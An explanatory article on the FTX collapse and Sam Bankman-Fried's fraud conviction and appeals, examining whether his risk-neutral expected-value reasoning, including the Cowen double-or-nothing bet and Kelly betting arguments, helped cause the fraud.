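# The FTX collapse and the debate over expected-value maximising in effective altruism

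## Who was Sam Bankman-Fried to effective altruism, and what happened at FTX?

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that opened in 2019 and went bankrupt in November 2022, unable to return about $8 billion of its customers' money. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and he is serving a 25-year prison sentence. Until the collapse, he was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible. He was also its best-known example of someone who had gone into finance to give the money away. In March 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would accept double-or-nothing bets with the whole world as the stake. After FTX failed, people inside and outside the movement asked whether the reasoning behind that answer had contributed to his crimes.

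### Effective altruism and expected value

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It grew up around 2010, largely at Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. Members of that group pledge a tenth of their income to charities they judge especially effective. EA supporters have since paid for malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming, and research on pandemics and the dangers of advanced AI.

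Research of that last kind may achieve nothing or may matter enormously, so donors need a way to compare uncertain large benefits with certain smaller ones. The usual tool is expected value (EV), the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 lives, while another has a 10 per cent chance of saving 150 and a 90 per cent chance of saving nobody. The first has an expected value of 10 lives. The second has (0.1 × 150) + (0.9 × 0) = 15. A risk-neutral person ranks options by expected value alone, with no penalty for a wide spread of outcomes or a chance of ruin, and so picks the second programme. A more cautious donor could agree with the calculation and still choose the first.

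Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. It is a form of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. EA draws heavily on utilitarian writers, especially Peter Singer, but effective altruists need not be utilitarians. Someone can give a tenth of their salary to the best charity they can find and still believe that theft is wrong whatever the money is used for. Bankman-Fried was both a utilitarian and an effective altruist, and critics of the movement do not always distinguish the two.

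### From Stanford to the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried, born in 1992, grew up at Stanford, where both his parents taught law. His mother, Barbara Fried, has published philosophical work criticising the alternatives to consequentialism, the view that actions should be judged by their results. As a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he described himself on his blog as a utilitarian.

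In 2012 Bankman-Fried had lunch with MacAskill, then a young Oxford philosopher visiting Cambridge, Massachusetts. Bankman-Fried cared about animal welfare and was thinking of working for a charity in that field. MacAskill made the case to him for earning to give, which means taking a high-paid career to donate much of the income. Part of the argument is that a charity that loses one good applicant usually hires another who is nearly as good, whereas a trader who gives away half of a very large salary can pay for several charity workers who would not otherwise have a job.

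He took the advice and worked from 2014 to 2017 at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York, giving away a large share of his pay. After a short spell at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, he founded his own trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017. Its early business was arbitrage, buying bitcoin in the United States and selling it in Japan, where the price was then higher. Many of the first employees and some of the first lenders came from EA. In 2018 a group of staff quit after a dispute over how he ran the firm.

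FTX followed in 2019 and grew so fast that by 2022 customers were trading $10–15 billion a day on it, and Bankman-Fried was worth many billions on paper. In February 2022 his foundation opened the Future Fund, a grant-maker for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with MacAskill among its advisers. The fund said it hoped to give at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion, which would have made it one of the largest funders in EA. Its staff resigned together in November, as FTX was failing, and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

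Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism (EA) went well beyond donating money. A leading figure in the movement had suggested his career, EA supporters had helped to staff and finance his first company, and the profits were supposed to go to EA causes.

### How the collapse happened

A customer who sends $1,000 to an exchange sees a balance of $1,000 on a screen. At a bank that balance is a loan to the bank, which openly lends the money on, under capital rules and usually with deposit insurance behind it. FTX offered something else. Its terms told customers that their assets remained their own, and Bankman-Fried repeatedly said in public that the company kept them safe and did not invest them. An exchange that keeps this promise can survive a rush of withdrawals, because it holds what it owes. (Some FTX customers did agree to lend their assets to other traders, for interest, but that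 was a choice they made in their accounts.)

Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, meaning it stood ready to buy and sell at quoted prices so that others could trade at any time. FTX gave Alameda a line of credit for this work and let it run a negative balance. In *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026), the federal appeals court opinion reviewing the conviction, Judge Barrington Parker described how this arrangement became a way to take customers' deposits. As is normal after a guilty verdict, Parker drew the facts from the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the government. Most of them came from Bankman-Fried's lieutenants, who testified under cooperation agreements and so had reason to please prosecutors, though their accounts were consistent with each other.

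Customer money reached Alameda by two routes. Gary Wang, a co-founder of FTX and its chief technology officer, testified that some of the money customers thought they were paying into FTX went into an Alameda bank account. He also testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" for Alameda into the exchange's code, including a $65 billion credit line. Alameda could keep drawing on other customers' money even after its losses passed the limit at which FTX would automatically have closed any other trader's positions.

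Then cryptocurrency prices fell as the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Alameda's assets minus its debts fell from more than $40 billion at the end of 2021 to about $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders called in some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, then head of Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried directed her to repay them with FTX customers' money, and to send one lender a false balance sheet so that it would lend more. Other customer money went on investments, property and political donations. At sentencing, the authorities' list of spending also included outsized charitable donations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison*, so some of what Bankman-Fried gave away probably came from depositors. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, recalled that Bankman-Fried was "unsurprised" to learn that Alameda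 was borrowing $13 billion from the exchange.

FTX collapsed in nine days. On 2 November 2022 a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. It showed that a large part of the firm's wealth was in FTT, a token issued by FTX, whose price depended on confidence in FTX. Customers began to withdraw their money. The withdrawals pushed down the value of FTT and similar tokens, which weakened Alameda further and gave the remaining customers more reason to leave. Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter, "FTX is fine. Assets are fine," but later deleted the message. On 11 November he resigned as chief executive and FTX filed for bankruptcy, because it could not pay the customers who were asking for their money.

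Bankman-Fried told the jury that he had taken no customer funds, that his biggest mistake was running FTX without a risk management team, and that he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed the exchange $8 billion. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, concluded that Bankman-Fried had lied under oath, including when he claimed not to have known until weeks before the bankruptcy that customer money had been diverted.

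### Conviction, sentence and appeals

In November 2023 the jury found him guilty on all seven counts, two of wire fraud and five of conspiracy. Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in March 2024. Prosecutors had asked for 40 to 50 years and the defence for no more than six and a half. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for lenders to Alameda, and ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion. He said the length of the sentence reflected a risk, which he called far from trivial, that Bankman-Fried would one day be in a position "to do something very bad".

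All of Bankman-Fried's attempts to overturn the verdict have so far failed. On 28 April 2026 Kaplan rejected a motion for a new trial that Bankman-Fried had written himself, as Bloomberg reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried's Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026). The motion relied on what he presented as new evidence. Kaplan refused to let him withdraw it and, according to Bitcoin Magazine, called his claim that the government had threatened witnesses "wildly conspiratorial". On 12 June 2026 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York, upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. Parker called the government's evidence "conservatively stated, robust".

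News broke the same week that Bankman-Fried had requested a presidential pardon. The Justice Department's website lists his application, according to The Straits Times in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried seeking Trump pardon* (2026). He told Altus in a prison interview that he wanted a pardon (*Sam Bankman-Fried says he 'absolutely' wants a presidential pardon*, 2026). President Trump has said publicly that he will not grant one.

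A federal court denied Bankman-Fried's appeal in June. Some readers thought a court had turned him down again in August because ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) is dated 4 August, but the article describes the June decision, and an editor's note corrects the date of the denial. In September, Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court to take the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* gives the petition's two questions as whether evidence about victims' losses belongs in a fraud trial of this kind, and whether the forfeiture is so large as to be unconstitutional. The petition appeared to be still pending in early December 2026. Without a pardon or a win in court, he cannot leave prison before 2044.

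### Could the customers have been made whole?

Since the collapse, Bankman-Fried has maintained that FTX was illiquid, not insolvent. A company is illiquid when it owns enough to cover its debts but cannot turn it into cash in time, and insolvent when it owes more than it owns. He says customers' money was tied up in sound investments, and that everyone would have got it back if the withdrawals had come more slowly. He now cites the bankruptcy proceedings as proof. Molly White, who follows the case in the newsletter Citation Needed, wrote in late 2025 that they were on track to repay customers in full.

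"In full" refers to the dollar value of customers' claims, which the bankruptcy court fixed as of 11 November 2022, the day of the filing, when cryptocurrency prices were close to their lowest in two years. A customer who had left one bitcoin at FTX therefore had a claim for roughly $17,000. By October 2024, when the court approved the repayment plan, a bitcoin cost more than $60,000. The plan promised most customers somewhat more than 100 per cent of their claims, to make up for the delay, but that customer would still receive well under half a bitcoin, after waiting more than two years.

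The money for repayment is also weak evidence of FTX's condition in November 2022. As White pointed out, it came largely from the rise in cryptocurrency prices after the bankruptcy and from a lucky stake in Anthropic, an AI company whose value rose sharply. Bankman-Fried himself told the jury that he believed Alameda was worth about $10 billion after all its debts when he wrote the reassuring tweet, and that he deleted the tweet when the figure had fallen to just above zero. Even that small remainder depended on the market prices of tokens that few people would have wanted once FTX was gone. John Ray, the executive who took over the bankrupt company, told the court that the business Bankman-Fried left behind was "neither solvent nor safe". Customers had borne the risk of FTX's assets without agreeing to it, and the repayment terms gave most of them only a small part of the later gains.

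At trial, Kaplan barred the defence from arguing that Bankman-Fried had meant to pay the money back, and excluded evidence of what the investments were later worth. Bankman-Fried made these rulings the centre of his appeal. The Second Circuit rejected his challenge, relying on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision about a contractor who had won public painting work in Philadelphia by lying about a supplier. The Supreme Court held that a person who uses an important lie to get someone's money commits fraud even if he does not mean the victim to end up poorer.

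Parker applied the same rule to FTX. The fraud was complete as soon as the customers' money moved to Alameda under false assurances, even if Bankman-Fried sincerely expected to return it and the loss might have been temporary. Some customers had agreed to lend their assets for margin trading, but that didn't help him because none had agreed to a transfer to Alameda on false pretences. In any case, the jurors convicted him after hearing him testify that he thought Alameda's assets exceeded its debts.

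Fraud law does not weigh a likely gain against a possible loss. The jury had to decide whether Bankman-Fried deceived people to get their money, not how likely he thought he was to repay them or whether he thought the bet was worth taking.

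## What did Bankman-Fried say about double-or-nothing bets, and does the reasoning hold?

### The conversation with Tyler Cowen

Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried for his podcast on 6 January 2022 and released the episode on 9 March, eight months before FTX failed. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen asked whether a Benthamite (a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham) should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

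Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths were in "noninteracting universes". If they shared a universe, people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and a copy would add less than a whole Earth's worth of value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried also asked how anyone could know that these were the terms, but set that aside to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that maybe it would end in "an enormously valuable existence".

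The published transcript contains no plain yes to the game itself, but *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*, by investment managers Haghani and White (2022), gives a version with a "yeah" before and after the pure hypothetical. Bankman-Fried's defence of repeated play also makes little sense unless he had accepted the bet.

Cowen also asked Bankman-Fried which implications of utilitarianism he could not accept. He named none, but said that the mathematics works well only with finite numbers, and that expected-value reasoning breaks down if infinite happiness is possible. He knew of nobody who had thought about this and "come away feeling good about where they ended", but he did not think the problem could be ignored.

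At the sentencing in March 2024, Judge Kaplan called Bankman-Fried a man "willing to flip a coin" over the existence of life on Earth. Cowen (2024) quoted the remark alongside the old transcript in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*.

### What happens when the game repeats

Measured in present-day Earths, one round of the bet has an expected value of (0.51 × 2) + (0.49 × 0) = 1.02, which is 2 per cent better than refusing. After n rounds, there is a 0.51ⁿ chance of having 2ⁿ Earths and otherwise nothing is left, so the expected value is 0.51ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ.

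| Rounds | Chance that anything survives | Earths if it does | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |

A player who has survived nine rounds owns 512 Earths and can swap them for a 51 per cent chance of 1,024, worth 522 on average. A risk-neutral player would swap, and would do so at every later round for the same reason. The chance of surviving n rounds is 0.51ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero, so a player who never stops destroys everything with probability 1, typically within the first few rounds.

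Never stopping does not maximise expected value, because it leaves no Earths at all and so has an expected value of zero, the lowest of any plan. But every plan to stop after a fixed number of rounds has a lower expected value than the plan with one more round. There is therefore no best plan, and a player who maximises expected value one round at a time ends up following the worst one. Only someone who quits at some point can reach Bankman-Fried's enormously valuable existence, and a risk-neutral player never has a reason to quit.

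In arguments about FTX, people usually call a repeated bet of this kind a St. Petersburg bet, but the original St. Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, is different. A fair coin is flipped until it lands tails, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The expected value is (½ × 2) + (¼ × 4) + (⅛ × 8) + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end. A single play therefore has infinite expected value, although the player always wins a finite prize and has only a 1 in 512 chance of winning more than $1,000. Cowen's game has a modest, finite expected value at every stage and becomes ruinous only when it is repeated.

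### Should anyone accept the bet?

Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who ran the Future Fund for Bankman-Fried, had been working on this kind of problem for years. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worth taking, because it multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the probability of getting it by only a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is less than 1 in 10²¹.

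They prove that any theory of such choices must be one of three unattractive kinds. Under a reckless theory, we would give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Under a timid theory, we would sometimes refuse any increase in the prize, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. Under the third kind, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They leave this third option largely to other writers and focus mostly on the costs of the first two.

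Bankman-Fried's answer is the reckless one. After the collapse, some contributors to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, defended it by arguing that people reject the coin flip because they cannot picture what doubling the value of the world would take. The prize would have to be worth as much as everyone now alive and everything their descendants might achieve. Perhaps nobody would age or suffer any more. They suggested that many people might at least consider one flip for that, especially as nuclear war or a pandemic could end the present world anyway. This is a fair point about one flip, but the same defenders accept that the universe could eventually become so good that nothing would be worth risking it for. That puts a ceiling on value and so abandons the reckless view. Their prize is also better than the one Cowen offered, which was a second Earth. Anyone who thinks that creating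 a life does not make up for destroying one will not count a second Earth as doubling the world's value.

Anyone who consistently defends this reasoning also has to deal with infinite prizes. Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem of infinity follows from the finite answer with very few extra assumptions, although Bankman-Fried treated it as a separate unsolved problem. Given any sure good and any tiny probability, a reckless person prefers that probability of some much larger finite prize to the sure good. An infinite prize at the same odds is at least as good as the finite one, so they must prefer that to the sure good too. They would therefore trade every achievable good for any chance above zero of an infinite one.

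Putting a ceiling on value stops the game. A 51 per cent chance of even the best possible outcome is worth only 51 per cent of the ceiling, so a player quits once the world's value exceeds that level, and refuses the first round if it already does. But a ceiling also leads to some very odd judgements. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life come close to the ceiling. Then a fair coin that gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails counts as better than one that gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails.

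Distant events also start to matter. If many wonderful lives have already been lived in remote galaxies, the total may be so near the ceiling that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty here adds almost nothing. Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives a version in which the right choice between two rescues on Earth depends on whether a stranger in another galaxy attempts a rescue too.

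The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory offers another way to be cautious. It gives a good reason to refuse Cowen's bet, but it doesn't protect against ruin in general. In her theory, a chooser can give extra weight to bad outcomes by replacing each probability p with a weight r(p). Suppose the weight is p². A 51 per cent chance then counts as about 0.26, so one round of Cowen's game is worth 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 Earths, and the player refuses. If Cowen had offered four Earths instead of two, however, the round would be worth 1.04 and the player would keep accepting, with the same 0.12 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds. Beckstead and Thomas argue more generally that unless value has an upper limit, a big enough prize outweighs any risk weighting of this kind.

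Giving extra weight to the worst cases also has a disturbing consequence for utilitarians. The far future might contain vast misery, and some philosophers argue that a utilitarian who gives enough weight to that possibility should sometimes prefer human extinction, which would prevent it. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (2024) replies that even someone that cautious might do better to work on the future dangers directly.

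Ignoring very small probabilities works no better. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a player may plan 17 rounds, which leaves a 1 in 94,000 chance of survival, but not 18. If the player decides one round at a time, the threshold never applies, because no single round has a very small chance of survival.

One Forum commenter had more sympathy than most for the defence of the coin flip, but was too unsure about maximising expected value to stake the universe on it. That caution seems sensible but is harder to turn into a rule than it looks. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people who are unsure which theory is right take expectations across theories, any credence in a reckless theory makes their overall choices reckless.

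Anyone who plays Cowen's game is also betting on behalf of everyone else. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022) discusses a principle that someone choosing for other people should defer to their attitude to risk, and be cautious where it is unknown. Under that principle, Bankman-Fried's own attitude to risk would not be enough to justify playing.

Accepting the bet is therefore coherent but has serious drawbacks, and each way of refusing it has drawbacks too. This does not settle how a donor should handle money.

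### Kelly betting and the altruistic donor

A person who is risk-neutral about welfare is also risk-neutral about money only if each extra dollar does as much good as the one before. Bankman-Fried argued that this is nearly true for a donor, and used the argument to reject the standard advice on how much to bet.

That advice is the Kelly criterion, a rule that sets the size of a bet to maximise the long-run growth rate of a bankroll. John Kelly published it in 1956, although, as *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of notes on a Stanford website, points out, Bernoulli had arrived at the same logarithmic formula for single bets centuries earlier. Suppose a gambler stakes a fraction f of the bankroll, again and again, on an even-money bet with probability p of winning. Each win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. Over many rounds the growth rate per round settles at

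g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

The expected logarithm of wealth is highest where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. For Cowen's odds, f = 0.02. A Kelly bettor would stake 2 per cent of the bankroll and would typically need about 3,500 rounds to double it. The growth disappears at a stake of 4 per cent, and the bankroll tends to shrink at higher stakes. Cowen's game allows only a stake of 100 per cent, so a Kelly bettor would refuse to play.

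In a Twitter thread on 10 December 2020, Bankman-Fried imagined someone with $100,000 who could make a single bet with a 10 per cent chance of getting 10,000 times the stake. Under the Kelly criterion, that person would bet about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would bet more like $50,000, because his utility was "closer to linear". He planned to give the winnings away, and he reasoned that the world's problems cost trillions to fix. Even a logarithmic utility curve, he argued, is almost straight over the range of one person's wealth when that wealth is added to a trillion dollars.

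Bankman-Fried argued against betting all $100,000 because someone who loses everything can never bet again. This conflicts with valuing every dollar equally. If dollars have linear value and later bets grow with the bankroll, staking everything still has the highest expected value. Holding half back makes sense only if the first dollars are worth more than the last.

Caroline Ellison, who later testified about Bankman-Fried's talk of coin flips, seems to have gone further. A Tumblr blog attributed to her said that most people avoid such bets because they don't want to lose all their money, and that "this blog endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage". Gawker's *Are These Caroline Ellison's Tumblrs?* reported only a rumour that she had written it, but later critics treat it as hers.

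One of those critics, Constantin, argues in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* that Bankman-Fried had misunderstood Kelly. Constantin notes that the formula follows from repeated betting, without assuming that money has logarithmic value, and that in the long run a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who stakes any other fraction. This is right, but being almost certainly richer is a different goal from being richer on average. After ten rounds at Cowen's odds, the Kelly bettor is ahead of the all-in bettor 99.88 per cent of the time, yet has an expected bankroll of only 1.004 times the original, against 1.22 for the all-in bettor. Constantin says that the all-in strategy wins only through outcomes of zero probability, but as a commenter on the essay pointed out, such outcomes add nothing to an expected value. After any finite number of rounds, an unbroken winning streak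 still has a small, real probability, and for someone who values money linearly, its payoff is large enough to give the all-in strategy the higher expected value. *On Kelly and altruism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise concludes that someone maximising an expected value has no reason to follow Kelly as well.

Defenders of risk neutrality on the EA Forum have used a story about a village where all 1,024 residents have a fatal parasite. A donor has one gold coin, enough to cure one person, and a pharmacist offers double-or-nothing bets with a 51 per cent chance of winning. If the donor plays until the coin has become 1,024 or is gone, each resident's chance of a cure is 1 in 840, compared with 1 in 1,024 without the bets, so the defenders conclude that every resident should want the donor to gamble. Commenters replied that the story compares betting everything with not betting at all.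 If the donor could stake a hundredth of a coin at a time and play for as long as necessary, a strategy close to Kelly would save the whole village more than 94 per cent of the time.

The case for large stakes depends on whether each extra dollar a donor has does as much good as the last. Bankman-Fried defended that view in a February 2022 interview, released in April, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation. He said there was no point at which doing more good stopped mattering, because "more good is more good", and that a donor could spend at least $100 billion before running out of good uses (80,000 Hours, 2022). The host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that from an altruistic point of view it was "not so crazy" to stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, and Bankman-Fried completely agreed. Matt Yglesias, in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*,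 recalled hearing the same idea privately and thinking he had an off-the-record scoop.

Money can still do some good after $100 billion without doing as much good as it did at the start, so the argument has a gap. The Future Fund backed many small, new organisations, and as Constantin says, the first million dollars to such a group usually does more good than the tenth. *On Kelly and altruism* points out that the thread's trillion-dollar argument uses the wrong figure, the cost of solving the world's problems, when what matters is how much other people are giving to the same causes.

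If the good that a cause can do rises with the logarithm of its total funding, a double-or-nothing bet with a 51 per cent chance of winning is worth taking only when the donor's money makes up less than about 4 per cent of that total. A donor who supplies half of the total needs a 63 per cent chance of winning. Someone with $5,000 to give to malaria charities can therefore be very nearly risk-neutral, but Bankman-Fried could not, because his fund was set to be one of the largest in its field.

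Wiblin later took much the same position in public. According to the notes for the April episode, anyone choosing between a certain $1 billion to donate and a 10 per cent chance of $15 billion should take the gamble, because its expected value is higher. Two weeks after the bankruptcy, in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, he said he would lean towards the certain $1 billion, because $15 billion would multiply the funding available to the causes Bankman-Fried cared about most between two and five times, and the last grants would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. He would still gamble if the amounts were a thousandth as large. He also warned that donors' fortunes tend to fall together in a recession, so a donor who loses a bet can't assume that others will fill the gap.

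### How real bets differ from the hypothetical

In the Cowen interview, Bankman-Fried dismissed the question of how anyone knows that the odds are what they seem, but it matters a great deal for real bets. If a bet that seems to have a 51 per cent chance of winning really has a 50 per cent chance, the expected gain is zero. If the true chance is 52 per cent, the expected gain is double what it seemed, but overestimates are more common than underestimates among the bets people actually take. Suppose a trader examines 100 fair bets, and the estimates of the odds have a standard deviation of one percentage point. About 16 of the bets will appear to have a 51 per cent chance or better, and the best will appear to have about 52.5 per cent. A trader who picks the highest estimates is mostly picking errors. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse, and it is worst for someone who stakes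 everything on a thin margin.

Bankman-Fried's estimates were shaky. He told 80,000 Hours there was less than a 10 per cent chance he would give away under $1 billion, and FTX was bankrupt nine months later. One bad outcome cannot prove a forecast wrong, but he also admitted he was partly making the numbers up.

A lost bet can also harm people other than the gambler. At a 51 per cent chance of winning, a double-or-nothing bet has an expected gain of two cents per dollar staked. If losing also does harm worth a fraction h of the stake to other people, the expected gain per dollar becomes 0.51 − 0.49(1 + h), which is negative once h is just over 4 per cent. A philanthropist's losses could easily do that much damage. Wiblin pointed to people who build careers and organisations around a foundation's promised money and are left with half-finished work when it vanishes.

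Finally, the stake may belong to someone else. Suppose an exchange bets a customer's $1,000 at these odds without asking. If it wins, it returns the deposit and keeps the other $1,000. If it loses, the customer has nothing. The customer's expected balance falls from $1,000 to $510 while the exchange's expected gain is $510, so the expected total rises by $20. The bet therefore makes sense for maximising expected dollars, but probably not for maximising expected welfare, because the argument for linear value was about donations, and losing savings hurts people more than gaining the same amount helps them.

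## Did expected-value thinking help to cause the fraud?

People who blame expected-value thinking for the fraud can mean three things. One is that Bankman-Fried calculated that taking customers' money was a good bet. Another is that he made no such calculation, but being comfortable with huge risks and taking moral rules lightly made it easier for him to steal. The third is more about the movement's people than its ideas, and holds that effective altruism gave him staff, early lenders and a good reputation, which he used. The jury did not have to choose between these accounts, because prosecutors had to prove that he meant to deceive people, but not why.

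### Did he calculate that fraud was worth it?

Judge Kaplan believed that it did. Guzman (2024) quotes him in *Inside the Courtroom Where SBF Was Sentenced to 25 Years* as saying that Bankman-Fried weighed "the cost of getting caught, discounted by probability or improbability", against the gain from getting away with it. Guzman agreed, because Bankman-Fried, while under house arrest, had talked to him about the expected value of going to trial compared with taking a plea deal. That conversation shows how Bankman-Fried thought about a legal risk after his arrest, but it is much weaker evidence of what he was thinking in 2021 or 2022.

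Kaplan was building on the defence's plea for a lighter sentence. Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, wanted to show that his client was neither greedy nor cruel. "He makes decisions with math in his head," Mukasey said, according to Axios' *It haunts me every day*. The prosecutor, Nicolas Roos, replied that this was troubling, because it meant that if Bankman-Fried "thought the mathematics would justify it, he would do it again". White's *25 years for Sam Bankman-Fried* gives a fuller version of Mukasey's speech, in which he said that his client thought in probabilities about everything. But Mukasey was asking for mercy rather than giving evidence, and he never said that Bankman-Fried had estimated his chances of being caught, a claim that Kaplan added.

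The closest thing to a calculation in the trial evidence dates from 2021. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried gave her a list of hypothetical setbacks, such as a fall in the price of FTT, and asked how risky it would be for Alameda to put another $3 billion into venture investments. White's *The FTX trial, day five* reports that Ellison concluded Alameda would find it much harder, or "almost impossible", to repay its loans if lenders called them all in at once. She told the court she had believed Alameda would then need FTX customers' money to repay the loans. Bankman-Fried made the investments anyway, and much of what she had feared happened in June 2022.

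This shows that he asked for an estimate of the risk, got an unfavourable answer and went ahead. But Ellison was analysing the investments, not the fraud, and it is unclear from White's report how plainly she warned him at the time about customers' money. Alameda was also already using that money. Ellison said Bankman-Fried had told her to take about $1 billion of it to help buy back the FTX shares held by Binance, a rival exchange. There may therefore never have been a single moment when he had to choose between fraud and honesty.

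An exchange from 2020 supports Kaplan's theory more directly. Ellison worried that auditors would notice Alameda trading with customers' funds, and Bankman-Fried told her they wouldn't look at that. If she remembered this correctly, he had at least thought about the chance of detection and judged it low.

William MacAskill doubts that Bankman-Fried, whom he had introduced to effective altruism, made any careful calculation. In Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024), he told the host, Spencer Greenberg, that he had feared the trial would turn up a spreadsheet entitled "cost-benefit analysis of fraud". None appeared, which is some evidence for his view, since prosecutors had Ellison's risk analyses and the help of three insiders. It isn't conclusive, because Bankman-Fried often used messaging apps that soon deleted messages,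 and he was quick enough with numbers to do a rough sum in his head.

MacAskill also argues that the fraud had hugely negative expected value, so that no utilitarian could have thought it worthwhile. But this shows only that if Bankman-Fried did make a calculation, he made it badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secretly using customers' money brings a gain of 1 if it works and a loss of 10 if it fails. Someone who puts the chance of success at 95 per cent gets an expected value of (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 10) = 0.45, and goes ahead. If the real chance is 80 per cent, the expected value is 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. Naive expected-value maximising means trusting an estimate like the first one without allowing for error.

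The choice may also have looked different to Bankman-Fried by June 2022, when lenders were demanding their money. If Alameda had defaulted, customers would probably have discovered how much it already owed them. A person who expects to be ruined anyway has little of his own to lose by gambling with other people's money, whatever he thinks about utilitarianism. So Bankman-Fried's decision to repay the lenders from customers' deposits is weaker evidence about his philosophy than his decision to make the investments in 2021, when he could still have stopped.

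MacAskill's remaining argument comes from *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar crime by Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School. As MacAskill summarises it, people who commit these crimes rarely weigh the costs and benefits, and often do not think of their actions as fraud. The victims are far away, the harm comes later, and in the meantime everyone praises them. One of Soltes's examples is the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who nearly adopted a payment scheme that sent other people to prison, but a good lawyer told him not to.

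This is useful evidence about fraud in general, but MacAskill admits that it is weaker for someone as unusual as Bankman-Fried. It is weaker still because one of the unusual things about Bankman-Fried was that he calculated expected values all the time, which is the habit in question. MacAskill also has a stake in the answer. He advised Bankman-Fried's foundation and is the best-known advocate of effective altruism, so it would reflect badly on him if the movement's reasoning had led to the crime.

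Nobody has shown that Bankman-Fried estimated the value of committing fraud and acted on the result. He does seem to have occasionally considered whether the money would run out and whether anyone would notice.

### Did his outlook make the fraud easier?

There is better evidence for this, mostly from Ellison. According to The Block's *Inside the trial* (2023), she testified that Bankman-Fried called himself "truly risk neutral" and said he would flip a coin that destroyed the world if it came up tails, as long as heads made the world more than twice as good. He applied the same attitude to Alameda's finances. She said he told her to borrow as much as she could on any terms she could get. Alameda then invested money that lenders could recall at any time in young companies whose shares it could not quickly sell.

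Ellison also testified that Bankman-Fried thought only maximising utility mattered, and that rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" did not fit into that framework (Weiss, 2023, *Caroline Ellison's latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes*). His views slowly influenced hers. She said that when she started at Alameda, she would not have believed that within a few years she would be taking customers' money and sending false balance sheets to lenders.

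Ellison was a cooperating witness who had pleaded guilty to similar charges, and she had a reason to portray herself as led astray by a persuasive boss. Her account of the coin flip is easy to believe, because Bankman-Fried had said much the same to Tyler Cowen on a public podcast, but there is less independent support for what she said about his views on lying and stealing.

Some of that support comes from Bankman-Fried himself. On 15 November 2022, four days after the bankruptcy, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper asked him in Twitter messages whether the "ethics stuff" had been mostly a front. Futurism reported that he answered "Yeah" and added that this was not all of it, "but it's a lot". Many people took this as a confession that he had never believed in effective altruism.

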